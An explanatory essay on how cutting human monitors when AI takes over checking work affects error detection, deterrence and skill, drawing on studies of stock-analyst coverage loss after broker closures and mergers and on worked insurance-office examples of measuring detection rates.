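# What is lost when human monitors leave work that AI now does

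## Human monitors, what they catch, and why their departure is hard to measure

Human oversight of AI is the work people do to find and correct the errors of an AI system in use. Its aims include detecting errors and taking over when the system fails. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe it as a deliberate activity, for which an organisation has to name overseers, train them, and give them both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the power to step in. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but Gaube and colleagues find that the roles involved remain unclear and that overseers can easily miss wrong outputs.

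When an AI system takes over work that people used to do, someone has to decide how many of the people who checked that work to keep. Banks already face this decision. Butcher (2026), in *A bank appears to have fired 30%+ of its London equity*, reported that the private bank Berenberg had cut about 30 of roughly 100 people in equity research, and that a spokesperson had mentioned adjusting teams to AI.

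A monitor is a person or organisation that examines others' work or conduct and can reveal errors in it, such as an auditor, a safety inspector, or a second radiologist who rereads a scan. An organisation that keeps too many monitors wastes money on checks that find little, but one that keeps too few lets errors through and may not notice, because the monitors who would have found them have left.

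The best causal evidence on such departures comes from stock research, where companies lost analysts because brokerage firms closed or merged, for reasons unrelated to the companies. Brokerages don't hire analysts mainly to catch fraud, so it helps to know what analysts do and how they come to notice problems.

### What a stock analyst does, and who pays for it

An analyst at a brokerage follows a small group of companies, usually in one industry, and publishes earnings forecasts, reports and recommendations to buy, hold or sell their shares. Kelly and Ljungqvist (2009), in *Testing Asymmetric-Information Asset Pricing Models*, found that the average analyst at the 43 brokerages they studied covered eight companies. Analysts draw on public filings but are also usually in contact with the companies, according to the UK Investment Research Review (2023), an inquiry into the British research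 market. Analyst coverage is the number of brokerage analysts who regularly publish research on a company, and a coverage loss is a fall in that number.

Brokerages usually do not charge for the reports, according to *Analyzing Analyst Recommendations*, a guide for investors from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They recover the cost from trading commissions, dealing in shares on their own account and investment banking. Kelly and Ljungqvist call this a public goods problem because research leaks so easily that clients are reluctant to pay for it.

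In 2018, European rules began requiring fund managers to pay for research separately from trading. Britain and the EU have since relaxed this requirement. The UK's financial regulator, the FCA, lets fund managers pay for the two together again under its *Investment research payment optionality for fund managers* (2025). The EU set 6 June 2026 as the start of its own looser rules, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *The Long and Winding Road (Back) to Bundling*.

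Under any of these schemes, the number of people watching a company depends on how much money its shares generate for others, rather than on how much watching the company needs. Small companies often have too few analysts because the trading in their shares would not cover an analyst's cost.

Analysts come across misconduct during their ordinary work. To forecast a company's earnings, an analyst has to make its accounts fit together and fit the rest of the industry, and will question a figure that doesn't fit. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced who first brought alleged frauds to light at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Excluding cases that came out through a company's own governance, auditors and analysts together exposed 24 percent of the remaining 152. Auditors alone exposed 10.5 percent, which leaves about 13.5 percent for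 analysts, compared with 7 percent for the Securities and Exchange Commission and 17 percent for employees.

Analysts gained little by speaking up. Those who exposed a fraud were no more likely to be promoted than analysts elsewhere who covered the same company and kept quiet, although they were less likely to be demoted. A harsh report can also lose the analyst's employer a banking client. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Enron and Stock Analyst Objectivity*, virtually none of the analysts covering the energy company Enron urged investors to sell, even as late as November 2001, a month before it filed for bankruptcy. Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with starting the exposure. Enron had plenty of analysts, so the number of monitors is at best a rough guide to what they catch.

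### Four kinds of loss

When monitors leave, four different things can go with them: detection, deterrence, shared knowledge and future skill.

The obvious loss is detection, since errors that somebody would have caught now pass through. The size of this loss is hard to estimate from past catches, because they include only the errors somebody found. Dyck and colleagues note that their own data omit frauds that nobody ever caught and frauds that insiders stopped early.

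Monitors also deter errors. People who expect their work to be checked are more careful or more honest, and some of them change their conduct when the checking stops. Lindsey and Mola (2013), in *Analyst Competition and Monitoring*, found that companies that lost all their analysts went from understating their earnings to inflating them, compared with similar companies that kept theirs, within the discretion that accounting rules allow. While monitors are in place, a count of the errors they catch leaves out the ones they deter, because those errors never happen.

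Monitors also tell other people what they learn. An analyst's report goes to many investors at once, and when the analyst leaves, each of them has to find a substitute or do without. Kelly and Ljungqvist expect hedge funds to find one cheaply and small private investors mostly to do without. The result is information asymmetry, meaning that some investors know more than others. Chen, Kelly and Wu found in *Sophisticated Investors and Market Efficiency* that hedge funds gathered more information of their own after brokerages closed, and earned higher abnormal returns on the affected shares. Their trading also partly restored market efficiency. So some of the lost information was replaced, but fewer investors had it.

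The loss of skill takes longer to appear. An organisation that cuts its junior checkers may catch as many errors as before for a year or two, as long as experienced people remain, but then have nobody to replace them when they leave. The UK Investment Research Review found that research on a company can be hard to restart once it has been cut, and that the 2018 payment rules had reduced the number of people qualified to do it. Toulon's *Portfolio managers are safe from AI. Analysts are not* quotes a report in which AIMA, the hedge fund trade body, likewise warns that firms may need new ways to give future portfolio managers the experience that forms their judgement if AI takes over junior analysis.

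A manager who tracks only one of these losses can miss the others. For example, an automated checker (an AI or other software system that does checking people used to do or still do alongside it) might detect everything the human monitors did and still leave the organisation with no one able to check it.

### Why watched and unwatched fields do not compare

The simplest way to value monitors, comparing places with and without them, is badly misleading in stock research because analysts choose what they watch.

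McNichols and O'Brien (1997), in *Self-selection and analyst coverage*, found that analysts started covering companies when they had favorable information about them and dropped companies when they had unfavorable information. They studied 523 analysts and 3,774 companies, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' summary of the research, *The Trouble with Good News* (1997). Companies that analysts had just added earned a higher return on equity than those they already covered, companies they had dropped earned a lower one, and companies that none of them covered earned the lowest. *Uncovering Expected Returns* (2016) starts from the premise that analysts with limited time will spend it on companies they expect to do well. Anyone who compared covered with uncovered companies would therefore credit analysts with causing success that they had only predicted.

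Analysts tend to drop a company when trouble is coming, so comparing the company before and after they leave would make their departure look like the cause of bad results they had foreseen. Kelly and Ljungqvist looked at 10,349 cases, each one company in one quarter, in which a brokerage had dropped a company for reasons other than its own closure. They compared the next earnings announcement with what the remaining analysts had been forecasting before the brokerage left. The earnings surprise, the gap between the two, was on average 16.5 percent more negative than in the sample as a whole. No such pattern followed when a brokerage closed its whole research department.

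Selection can also bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Lindsey and Mola found that companies without analysts were more likely to regain coverage if they had been inflating their earnings. The analysts may have been misled by the inflated figures, or they may have gone where scrutiny was most needed. Either way, the newly covered companies would look worse than those still without coverage, and a careless reader would conclude that analysts make reporting less honest. Because the bias can go in either direction, a raw comparison does not provide a reliable upper or lower bound.

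### Fewer reported errors

Suppose nevertheless that an organisation has no selection problem at all: its monitors check whatever arrives. It can still misread its own records, because the number of errors reported depends on how many errors there are and on how hard anyone looks. The detection rate is the share of the errors present that a checker catches, so

errors reported = errors present × detection rate.

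Suppose an insurance office that handles 10,000 claims a year brings in an AI system to process them and cuts its monitors from ten to four.

| | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Errors present | 200 | 300 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 30% |
| Errors reported | 120 | 90 |
| Errors missed | 80 | 210 |

Reported errors fall by a quarter, even though actual errors rise by half and the number that reach customers more than doubles. A manager who sees only the row for reported errors will think the new arrangement is working. If the detection rate had stayed at 60 percent, the same 90 reports would be good news, because there would be only 150 errors in all. To distinguish the two situations, the office needs a separate estimate of the detection rate, for instance from seeded errors, which are known errors planted among the real cases to test whether checkers find them.

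A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of sound cases that a checker wrongly flags as errors. A monitor who flagged every claim would catch every error but be useless. Even a low false-alarm rate adds up when most cases are sound. If the ten original monitors wrongly flagged 2 percent of the 9,800 sound claims, they raised 196 false alarms alongside their 120 real catches, and somebody had to spend time on each false alarm. The sensitivity index combines the two rates to measure how well a checker tells errors from sound cases.

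### Natural experiments and difference-in-differences

The ideal study would remove monitors at random. In Kelly and Ljungqvist's version for stock research, someone bans analysts from covering companies chosen by lottery and then observes what happens to the shares. Researchers can't do this, so they look for a natural experiment, an event outside their control that changes one thing for some subjects almost as if at random. A brokerage that gives up research because the business loses money comes close. Its analysts stop covering good and bad companies alike, so the coverage loss is exogenous, meaning its cause is unrelated to the company that loses the analyst.

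However, other things change in the meantime. For example, markets may fall and trading may decline for everyone. Difference-in-differences accounts for this by subtracting the change among similar unaffected subjects from the change among affected ones over the same period.

Take the bid-ask spread, the gap between the price at which dealers will buy a share and the higher price at which they will sell it. Dealers widen it when they fear trading against someone who knows more than they do, so researchers use it as a sign of information asymmetry. Suppose, with invented figures, that companies which lost an analyst had an average spread of 100 cents per $1,000 of shares before the loss and 112 cents after it. Similar companies that kept their analysts went from 98 to 106. The estimate is

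(112 − 100) − (106 − 98) = 12 − 8 = 4 cents.

Looking only at the affected companies would have given 12 cents, most of which came from a change that all the companies shared. Comparing the two groups only after the loss would have given 6 cents, but 2 of those were there from the start. The estimate of 4 cents assumes that without the loss the affected companies would have changed by the same amount as the others, which no one can check directly.

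Even a perfect natural experiment does not solve the insurance office's problem if the outcome is a count of reported errors, because fewer monitors will report fewer errors whatever the true number. Spreads avoid this problem because they come from trading and do not depend on analysts reporting anything. But spreads are very different from an error count, so using the stock-market evidence to set staffing requires several steps of inference.

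The first step is to find a clean case of monitors withdrawing and measure what changed for investors and in how the companies behaved. The second is to test how far that estimate holds up and whether it applies outside finance. That test should come before anyone converts the estimate into a change in the detection rate, adjusts for the checking that AI takes over, and allows for the fading skill of the people who stay. Together, these figures determine how much oversight capacity to keep, meaning the people, skill, time, access and authority available to find and correct an AI system's errors. The organisation then has to keep testing whether that capacity works.

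## What broker closures and mergers show about losing an analyst

Two kinds of event remove analysts almost at random. Some banks gave up stock research, so their analysts stopped covering all their companies at once. Other brokerages merged and, when both had an analyst on the same company, usually kept only one.

### Closing a whole research department

Kelly and Ljungqvist found 43 firms that announced the closure of their US research departments between January 2000 and March 2008. The firms employed 557 analysts and included Wells Fargo Securities, the Dutch bank ABN Amro and several small regional brokerages. The closures ended coverage in 4,429 cases, counting one brokerage's research on one company as a case. These cases involved 2,181 companies, so the average affected company lost an analyst about twice.

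Before a closure, an average of 10.6 analysts covered each affected company, so a typical company lost about one analyst in eleven. Only seven companies lost their last analyst. The study therefore provides good evidence on companies that lose some of their coverage, but almost none on companies that lose all of it.

The brokerages closed these departments because research was no longer profitable. Trading commissions fell during the bear market of 2000 to 2003, and a legal settlement in 2003 made it harder to subsidise research from investment banking. ABN Amro cut 950 jobs in March 2002 when it left a loss-making American business. The cuts included 28 senior analysts who, with their junior colleagues, covered nearly 500 US stocks. The prospects of any one of those companies probably didn't influence the decision.

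Kelly and Ljungqvist left out brokerages that had only shrunk their research departments, because these firms had chosen which analysts to dismiss and the choice might have depended on the companies those analysts covered. They had included such firms in an earlier draft from January 2009, where they counted 14,939 coverage losses between 2000 and 2005. They also excluded the investment bank Lehman Brothers. It collapsed in 2008 for reasons unrelated to most of the companies its analysts followed, but Barclays took over its entire US research department, so the analysts' work continued.

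For each affected company, the researchers chose five control companies of similar size and with a similar ratio of book value to market value. Each control had at least one analyst covering it and lost none in the quarter before or after the closure. The estimates compare the change at the affected companies with the change at their controls, a method called difference-in-differences.

Investors also knew why coverage had ended. Brokerages have to send clients a notice giving the reason, and Wells Fargo's notices cited its "decision to exit the research business". Without such notices, investors might have suspected that the analyst was hiding bad news, and that suspicion alone could have lowered the share price.

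### Testing whether the closures were exogenous

A brokerage's stated reasons might not be its real ones. Kelly and Ljungqvist tested this mainly by comparing earnings surprises after ordinary terminations and after closures. Disappointing results followed ordinary terminations but not closures. The comparison covered 96,455 company-quarters and controlled for past returns, volatility, the number of brokerages covering the company and lasting differences between companies.

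A negative coefficient means that earnings fell short of forecasts. The coefficient was −0.267 (standard error 0.117) for ordinary terminations and +0.008 (standard error 0.172) for closures.

The estimate for closures is almost exactly zero, but its 95 percent confidence interval is wide, running from about −0.33 to +0.35, and includes the estimate for ordinary terminations. The test therefore found no sign of hidden bad news, but it can't rule out disappointments after closures as large as those after ordinary terminations. The argument for treating closures as exogenous relies more on the reasons for them and on two further checks.

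One check used the attacks of September 11, 2001, which killed nearly 30 analysts at the brokerages Keefe, Bruyette & Woods and Sandler O'Neill. Over the next three weeks, the two firms announced the end of coverage in 356 cases. Nobody had chosen which companies would lose an analyst. On the day of the announcement, the companies' shares fell by 0.87 percentage points more than expected from the overall market's movement. Compared with other companies in the same industry, however, the fall was statistically significant only over the longest period examined, which ended three days after the announcement. The industry comparison is more relevant because both brokerages specialised in financial companies, whose shares fell that month for other reasons too, so the check is weaker than the market comparison suggests.

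The other check used 51 companies that lost an analyst through a closure but were due to leave the stock exchange within 60 days. Investors had little reason to care about future research on these companies, and their share prices did not fall.

### Why the share price falls

Kelly and Ljungqvist explain the effect of a closure with a model that the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz published in 1980. While an analyst covers a company, every investor receives the same free estimate of what its shares will pay. When the analyst leaves, each investor has to decide whether to pay for an estimate. Some do, because they can profit from knowing more than others. But as more investors buy estimates, the share price reflects more of the information and there is less to gain from having it, so the rest do not find it worth the cost.

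The investors who remain uninformed can try to work out from the price what the others know. But they can't tell whether a price fell because informed investors learned something bad or because somebody needed cash and sold a lot of shares. On average they expect the same payoff as before but are less sure of it, so they want fewer shares at the old price. They sell, and the price falls until informed investors are willing to buy those shares.

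In a simplified version of the model, each investor's demand is

shares wanted = (expected payoff − price) ÷ uncertainty about the payoff,

where uncertainty means the variance of the payoff, given what that investor knows. Suppose there is one share per investor, the expected payoff is 100, and half of the investors buy their own information after the analyst leaves. The numbers are invented.

| | Everyone, with the analyst | Informed half, without the analyst | Uninformed half, without the analyst |
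|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Uncertainty | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Price | 96 | 95.20 | 95.20 |
| Shares held by each investor | 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The company's shares fall by about 0.8 percent even though it is as profitable as before. The lower price compensates buyers for the risk of trading with people who know more than they do.

If this explanation is right, prices should fall further where fewer investors can replace the analyst's research. Kelly and Ljungqvist approximated the number of such investors by the share of a company's stock held by institutions, such as mutual funds and pension funds. Prices fell 32.5 basis points further where institutional ownership was one standard deviation lower, the largest effect of any factor they tested. Prices also fell further at companies with more volatile earnings.

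It is less obvious whether losing a better analyst should do more harm. If the research was worthless, losing it does no harm. If it was extremely precise, informed investors' trades will reveal most of it through the price, so uninformed investors lose little. The harm should therefore be greatest when the research was moderately precise. The abstract of Kelly and Ljungqvist's August 2009 draft reports larger price falls where the lost information was noisier, but the version published in 2012 reports larger falls where it was more precise. The published wording is more reliable, because even the draft found that prices fell further after the loss of a more experienced analyst.

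### What changed after the closures

The estimates below come from the August 2009 draft. The published version uses three natural experiments and also finds that prices and uninformed investors' demand fall. Every figure except the share price is a change relative to the control companies.

| Outcome | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Bid-ask spread | 3, 6 and 12 months | +1.8%, +2.1%, +1.4% |
| Price impact of trading (Amihud measure) | 3, 6 and 12 months | +1.4%, +1.8%, +2.2% |
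| Days with a zero or missing return | 3, 6 and 12 months | +25.4%, +10.9%, +9.1% |
| Size of earnings surprises, in either direction | Later earnings announcements | +13.8% |
| Share price volatility at earnings announcements | Three days around each announcement | +14.3% |
| Share price, relative to a benchmark | Day of the closure announcement | −45 to −112 basis points |
| Share of stock held by institutions | Quarterly holdings before and after | +0.9 percentage points |

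Losing an analyst had only a small effect on everyday trading costs. A dealer's spread of 100 cents per $1,000 of shares would have risen to about 102 cents. The Amihud measure, which compares how far a share's price moves with how much money changes hands, rose by similarly small percentages. Because the measure is a logarithm, these percentages don't show the extra cost of a trade.

Days with a zero or missing return, a sign that a share is hard to trade, became less common at the companies that lost an analyst, probably because trading was getting easier across the whole market. The number of such days fell even more at the control companies. Without that comparison, losing an analyst would have appeared to make shares easier to trade.

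The effects were larger when companies announced their earnings. With less research beforehand, more of the news comes out that day, so forecasts are further off and prices jump more.

Some of this increase would happen even if the remaining analysts worked as before, because an average of fewer forecasts is less accurate. If analysts' errors were independent, going from 10.6 forecasts to 9.6 would increase the typical error of the average by about 5 percent. If analysts tend to make the same mistakes, the increase would be smaller. Companies with only a few analysts would see a larger increase, but 13.8 percent is still a lot to explain by averaging alone. Either the remaining analysts' forecasts got worse or earnings became harder to predict.

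The size of the price fall depends on the benchmark. Shares fell 112 basis points relative to what the overall market would predict, 78 after a further adjustment for company size and valuation, and 45 relative to their own industry. Kelly and Ljungqvist suggest that the industry figure is lower because a closure also affects the shares of similar companies. It could also be lower because the other two figures include the effect of bad industry news unrelated to analysts. The 45 basis point figure is the better choice for a cautious estimate.

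The fall had not reversed a month later, when the affected shares were still 129 to 238 basis points below their benchmarks. For the median company in the sample, the falls over the first few days amounted to between $4.6 million and $21.6 million of market value.

Institutions increased their holdings from 61.2 to 62.1 percent of the average affected company, while small investors sold. This fits the model, but the shift is small, and the researchers had only quarterly ownership data.

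### Mergers and the analysts who remain

A closure study based on share prices does not show what happens to the work of the remaining analysts. Hong and Kacperczyk examined this in *Competition and Bias* (2010), using mergers between brokerages. Analysts' earnings forecasts tend to be too optimistic, partly because a brokerage can lose a banking client over a harsh one. Hong and Kacperczyk wanted to know whether rival analysts limit this optimism.

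The study narrowed 32,600 mergers of financial institutions down to 15, between 1984 and 2005, in which both brokerages published forecasts on at least two of the same companies. It counted only the companies both had covered as affected.

The brokerage Paine Webber, for example, bought Kidder Peabody at the end of 1994. Kidder was in trouble after a scandal over its government bond trading, and its owner, General Electric, wanted to sell. Paine Webber covered 659 companies and Kidder 545, with 234 in common. The two firms had 101 analysts before the merger and 57 after it. Of Kidder's 51 analysts, only nine stayed, while 28 moved to other brokerages and 14 disappeared from the data. Many companies therefore lost an analyst because of a scandal they had no part in.

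Hong and Kacperczyk compared forecasts from the year before each merger with those from the year after. Their controls resembled the affected companies in size, valuation, past returns and number of analysts. Relative to these controls, the affected companies lost 1.02 analysts on average.

The researchers defined bias as forecast earnings per share minus actual earnings per share, divided by the previous year's share price. Average bias at the affected companies rose by 13 basis points, from a typical level of about 280. For a company with a $50 share price, this means that analysts who were already overestimating earnings by about $1.40 a share would overestimate them by another 6.5 cents. The increase in average bias was significant only at the 10 percent level. The bias of the median forecast rose by 16 basis points, which was significant at the 5 percent level.

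The average conceals large differences between companies with few analysts and those with many:

| Analysts before the merger | Rise in average bias | Equivalent on a $50 share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 78 basis points | 39 cents |
| 6 to 20 | 17 basis points | 8.5 cents |
| More than 20 | 3 basis points, not significant | 1.5 cents |

One explanation is that a single independent analyst can force the others to be honest, because bad news is embarrassing to ignore once someone has published it. In October 2007, Meredith Whitney, then a little-known analyst at the brokerage Oppenheimer, warned that Citibank might go bankrupt because of its mortgage holdings. More than twenty analysts covered the bank, and others reported the same news only after Whitney had.

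A company followed by more analysts is more likely to have at least one who is independent enough to publish bad news. Suppose each analyst has a 10 percent chance of being that independent. With *n* analysts, the chance of having at least one is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. Losing one of five analysts reduces that chance from 41 to 34 percent, while losing one of twenty reduces it only from 88 to 86 percent. The calculation assumes that analysts decide separately, which may be wrong when they all depend on the same company for access. A company might also find a small group easier to control. In that case, losing one analyst would matter most at companies with a moderate number, but Hong and Kacperczyk did not find that pattern.

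Bias might also have risen because the merged brokerages dismissed their less optimistic analysts. To check this, Hong and Kacperczyk excluded everyone employed by the merging firms and looked only at analysts elsewhere who covered the same companies. Their average bias still rose by 11 basis points. The departure of one monitor therefore changed the work of others who had kept their jobs at different firms. An organisation that assumes its remaining monitors will go on as before could underestimate what it loses by cutting some of them.

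Other tests also support the merger design. Actual earnings did not change relative to the controls, so the increase in bias came from the forecasts. Companies that only one of the merging brokerages had covered showed no meaningful change in coverage or bias. In the three years before the mergers, the affected companies and their controls had not been diverging.

Ordinary regression, which compares companies with more and fewer analysts, suggests that losing an analyst raises bias by at most 2 basis points. The estimate from the mergers is more than six times as large. Analysts prefer to cover companies they feel optimistic about, so the regression misses most of the benefit of an additional analyst.

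Having twenty analysts seems to protect a company's investors against biased forecasts, but there is no clear evidence that it protects them against the fall in share price when one leaves. Kelly and Ljungqvist found no significant relationship between how far the price fell and how many other analysts covered the company.

Adding forecasters seems to have the opposite effect to removing them. Jame, Markov and Wolfe (2017), in *Does Crowdsourced Research Discipline Sell-Side Analysts?*, studied Estimize, an open website that collects short-term earnings forecasts from the public. After Estimize added a company, brokerage analysts' short-term forecasts for it became less biased relative to those for similar companies, especially where few analysts had been competing. Their longer-term forecasts and recommendations, which people could not compare with Estimize's forecasts, did not change. This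 evidence is weaker than that from the mergers, because companies that attract forecasts on a public website may differ from others in ways that matching does not remove.

### What made up for part of the loss

All of these estimates measure the loss that remained after others had responded. Chen and colleagues found, for example, that hedge funds did more research of their own.

*Shaping Liquidity* (Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2014) found that when companies lost analysts for reasons unrelated to their own business, managers responded by giving investors more timely and informative earnings guidance, which made the shares easier to trade. But a company's guidance is a poor replacement for independent research when the company has something to hide. Whether managers also reported earnings less honestly once fewer analysts were watching is a separate question.

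The analysts may therefore have contributed more than the small changes in spreads suggest, with hedge funds and managers replacing part of what was lost. An organisation that removes its own monitors should not count on the same help. Hedge funds step in because they can make money from what they discover. In an insurance office, nobody outside can profit by finding errors in the claims files, and most outsiders can't see the files. Customers may complain when an error costs them money, but they may not notice it, and they have no reason to report an error in their favour.

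### Finding or creating a clean case inside an organisation

An organisation may already have clean cases in its records, such as a contractor that supplied reviewers going bankrupt or an office closing because its lease ran out. If two departments that reviewed the same files merged and kept one reviewer per file, that case resembles the brokerage mergers.

Cuts are much less useful as evidence when a manager chose which work no longer needed checking. A sensible manager first removes monitors from work that the AI system handles well. Errors there will stay rare after the cut, so monitors will seem to have been unnecessary everywhere.

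Anyone analysing such a case should confirm that the affected and unaffected units had similar trends beforehand. They also need a measure of errors that does not depend on the monitors who left, such as the detection of seeded errors or a fresh review of randomly chosen files by an outside team. They should count the decisions to remove monitors as well as the files affected. Kelly and Ljungqvist's 4,429 coverage losses came from only 43 closures, and the researchers widened their margins of error because companies that lost an analyst in the same closure may have had other things in common. An insurer that closes one review office has only one event to learn from, even if that office handled 50,000 claims.

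If the organisation has no suitable case, it can create one. A lottery to decide who loses monitors is impossible in the stock market, but an employer who has already decided to cut staff can fairly easily make the cuts in stages and draw lots for the order.

Suppose an insurer has 24 claims teams, each with ten monitors, and plans to reduce every team to four. It draws lots and cuts six teams each quarter. During the first quarter, the other 18 teams serve as controls. If the detection rate for seeded errors falls from 60 to 34 percent in the teams that were cut, and from 60 to 58 percent in those still waiting, the estimated effect is

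(34 − 60) − (58 − 60) = −26 + 2 = −24 percentage points.

The small decline in the waiting teams might mean that the seeded errors had become harder to spot. Without those teams for comparison, the insurer would have blamed this decline on the cuts.

Several things can spoil the comparison. The insurer should introduce the AI system in all 24 teams well before the first cut, or it won't be able to separate the effect of the AI from the effect of losing monitors. If some teams handle much harder claims than others, it should draw lots separately for the hard-claim and easy-claim teams, so that each stage includes both. Managers must not change the order after the draw. The waiting teams must not help the reduced ones with their checking, since this would make the cuts look less harmful and could make the waiting teams worse at their own work.

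The stages also limit how long the insurer can observe the effects. Once the last six teams have lost their monitors, the insurer has no teams left for comparison, and nine months is probably too short to see staff become less careful or the remaining monitors lose their skill. The insurer could choose a few teams at random to stay at full strength for another two or three years. This would cost money, but those teams would also still have experienced monitors if the cuts turned out to be a mistake.

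When the insurer draws lots, chance decides which customers face a greater risk of error first. But if it would otherwise cut all 24 teams at once, staging the cuts exposes fewer customers during the first nine months. The insurer should decide in advance how far the detection rate must fall before it stops the cuts. If the rate falls that far in the first quarter, the insurer has six teams to rebuild instead of 24.

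## How companies behave once fewer analysts watch them

Spreads, share prices and forecasts reflect what outsiders know about a company. An organisation deciding how many monitors to keep also needs to know whether people make more mistakes, or cheat more, when fewer monitors watch them. Several research groups have used the broker closures and mergers to study this in companies' accounts, chief executives' pay, takeovers and pollution. Nobody has a full list of the errors in company accounts, so studies of accounts use a substitute measure called abnormal accruals.

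### What abnormal accruals measure

A company's profit for the year differs from the cash it took in. If it delivers goods in December and the customer pays in February, the sale adds to this year's profit but next year's cash. If it buys a machine, the cash leaves at once, but accountants spread the cost over the machine's life. The gap between profit and cash from operations is the company's accruals. Managers have to make judgements to set them, such as how many customers will never pay, so a manager who wants a higher profit can choose optimistic assumptions.

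Researchers estimate the normal accruals for each company from its sales growth and its property and equipment, using the pattern across its industry that year. The abnormal part is whatever remains:

abnormal accruals = (profit − cash from operations) − normal accruals.

Suppose a company with $100 million of assets reports a profit of $8 million but takes in only $5 million of cash. The $3 million difference is its accruals. If similar companies have accruals of $1 million, its abnormal accruals are $2 million, or 2 percent of its assets.

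That $2 million could come from sales the company recorded too early, from a large order by a customer who pays slowly, or from buying another business, which can upset the usual relationship between a company's accounts. Many abnormal accruals are legal and some are sensible. But a company that invents cash as well as profit may have no abnormal accruals.

Abnormal accruals therefore can't show that any particular company misreported, but they are more useful for comparing groups. If they rise at companies that lost an analyst and not at similar companies, slow-paying customers are an unlikely explanation, because the affected companies' customers would have to start paying late just when the brokerages merged.

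### Accounts after a brokerage merger

Irani and Oesch (2013), in *Monitoring and Corporate Disclosure*, made this comparison for 13 brokerage mergers between 1994 and 2005. Both merging brokerages had covered each of the 1,179 affected companies, which lost an average of 1.12 analysts relative to other listed companies. The researchers measured the size of abnormal accruals, regardless of whether they raised or lowered profit, because either makes it harder to see how the company is doing.

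Abnormal accruals at the affected companies grew by 3 percent of assets relative to the controls, or by 2.5 percent after allowing for lasting differences between companies. Irani and Oesch put the increase at about 12 percent of a standard deviation, which is small compared with the ordinary differences between companies but large for the loss of roughly one analyst in 24. Before the mergers, abnormal accruals at these companies averaged about 12 percent of assets, but the median was under 5 percent. A minority of companies with very large accruals raises the average and may account for much of the increase.

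The timing supports the idea that the mergers were responsible. When Irani and Oesch pretended that each merger had happened a year earlier or later, they found no significant effect. Accruals also changed little at companies that only one of the merging brokerages had covered. Most of the individual mergers point to an increase in accruals, but only four of the increases are significant, and one merger was followed by a significant decrease. The overall estimate hardly changes when those four mergers are left out.

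Annual reports also grew by about 2,500 words and became slightly harder to read. Companies might write longer reports to bury bad news or to explain what the analyst used to explain, so this result adds little.

In an ordinary regression on the same kind of data, by contrast, companies with more analysts had slightly larger abnormal accruals, by 0.04 to 0.16 percent of assets for each additional analyst. This may be because analysts are drawn to fast-changing companies whose accounts are hard to read anyway.

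### Cash, pay and takeovers

Managers can also use a company's money for their own benefit without altering its accounts. Chen, Harford and Lin (2014), in *Do Analysts Matter for Governance?*, looked for signs of this after 46 brokerage closures and mergers between 2000 and 2010. The average number of analysts covering an affected company fell from 12.7 to 11.7.

The researchers first estimated how much a company's market value rises when it holds an extra dollar of cash. Investors value that dollar less if they expect managers to waste it. After a company lost an analyst, the extra dollar added about 33 cents less to its market value, a drop of roughly a sixth. There was no such drop at similar companies that kept their analysts. The drop occurred only at companies whose cash was increasing, which makes sense if investors were worried about waste. But this result measures investors' fears,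 which could have been mistaken.

After companies lost analysts, their chief executives' total pay rose by 10.8 percent relative to matched companies, and it still rose when the researchers excluded companies that had changed chief executives. Investors also reacted worse to takeovers. In the five days around the announcement, the buyer's shares did 1.3 percentage points worse than before, relative to matched buyers, and the chance that they fell short of what the market predicted rose by 9 percentage points.

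The pay result may have a more innocent explanation. Chen and colleagues found that part of the increase came from new share options, which tie an executive's future wealth to the share price. A board that knew fewer outsiders were watching might have granted them to keep the executive's interests aligned with the shareholders'. The takeover result is harder to explain innocently, although it too relies on investors' judgement of a deal in its first few days.

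Analysts can't veto a takeover or set anyone's pay, so if these decisions change when analysts leave, the analysts must have been deterring some bad ones. The insurance office example assumed that errors would rise after the office cut monitors. These findings are a reason to take such a rise seriously, at least where people know how closely others check their work and can gain from doing it badly.

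It is unclear how long the effects last. Chen and colleagues found no significant effects three or five years after the closures and mergers, by which time most of the companies had regained their coverage. Irani and Oesch found that the loss of coverage lasted for three years relative to the controls, while the increase in abnormal accruals shrank only from 2.5 to 1.8 percent of assets. The effects could last longer in an insurance office, because a checking team stays small until somebody decides to hire.

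### When scrutiny does harm

A manager who is about to miss a profit target can change how the company operates instead of changing its accounts. The manager can cut research, offer discounts to bring sales forward, or make more goods than the company needs so that each one carries a smaller share of the factory's fixed costs. Researchers call this real activities manipulation. Irani and Oesch (2014), in *Analyst Coverage and Real Earnings Management*, cite a survey of 401 financial executives in which 80 percent said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target.

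Chen and colleagues found that this behaviour increased by about 7 percent of a standard deviation when an analyst left. But Irani and Oesch found in their later paper that it decreased, mainly because companies spent more on research, advertising and administration. Both teams found that abnormal accruals increased.

Much of the disagreement between the two studies could come from how they measured manipulation. Irani and Oesch counted spending below the industry norm as more manipulation and spending above it as less. Chen and colleagues used the absolute value, so they counted a departure in either direction as manipulation. Suppose a company spent less than the norm on research while analysts were pressing it to meet targets, then more than the norm after one of them left. Irani and Oesch would record a fall in manipulation, while Chen and colleagues would count both periods as manipulation.

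| | Before the loss | After the loss | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending compared with the norm | $1 million below | $3 million above | $4 million more |
| Manipulation, keeping the direction | +1 | −3 | Falls by 4 |
| Manipulation, ignoring the direction | 1 | 3 | Rises by 2 |

The same company would support both findings. Chen and colleagues also had no control group for this part of their work; they compared the affected companies before and after they lost analysts, allowing for differences between years and industries. Irani and Oesch's result is the better guide to the direction of the change, because they kept the sign and used control companies.

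It is harder to say whether the extra spending was good for the companies. Managers may have restored research they had been cutting to please analysts, or they may have spent carelessly because fewer people were asking questions. *The Dark Side of Analyst Coverage* (He and Tian, 2013) provides some support for the first explanation. It reports that companies with more analysts produced fewer and less influential patents, and it uses brokerage closures and mergers to argue that the analysts were the cause. The paper attributes this to analysts pressing managers to meet short-term targets, which discourages research that takes years to produce results.

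Losing an analyst could make a company's accounts less reliable but its research stronger. Shareholders might even gain overall, since optimistic accounting within the rules does less direct damage to a business than cancelling a good project. If monitors also discourage useful work, an estimate of their value based only on the accounting problems they prevent will be too high.

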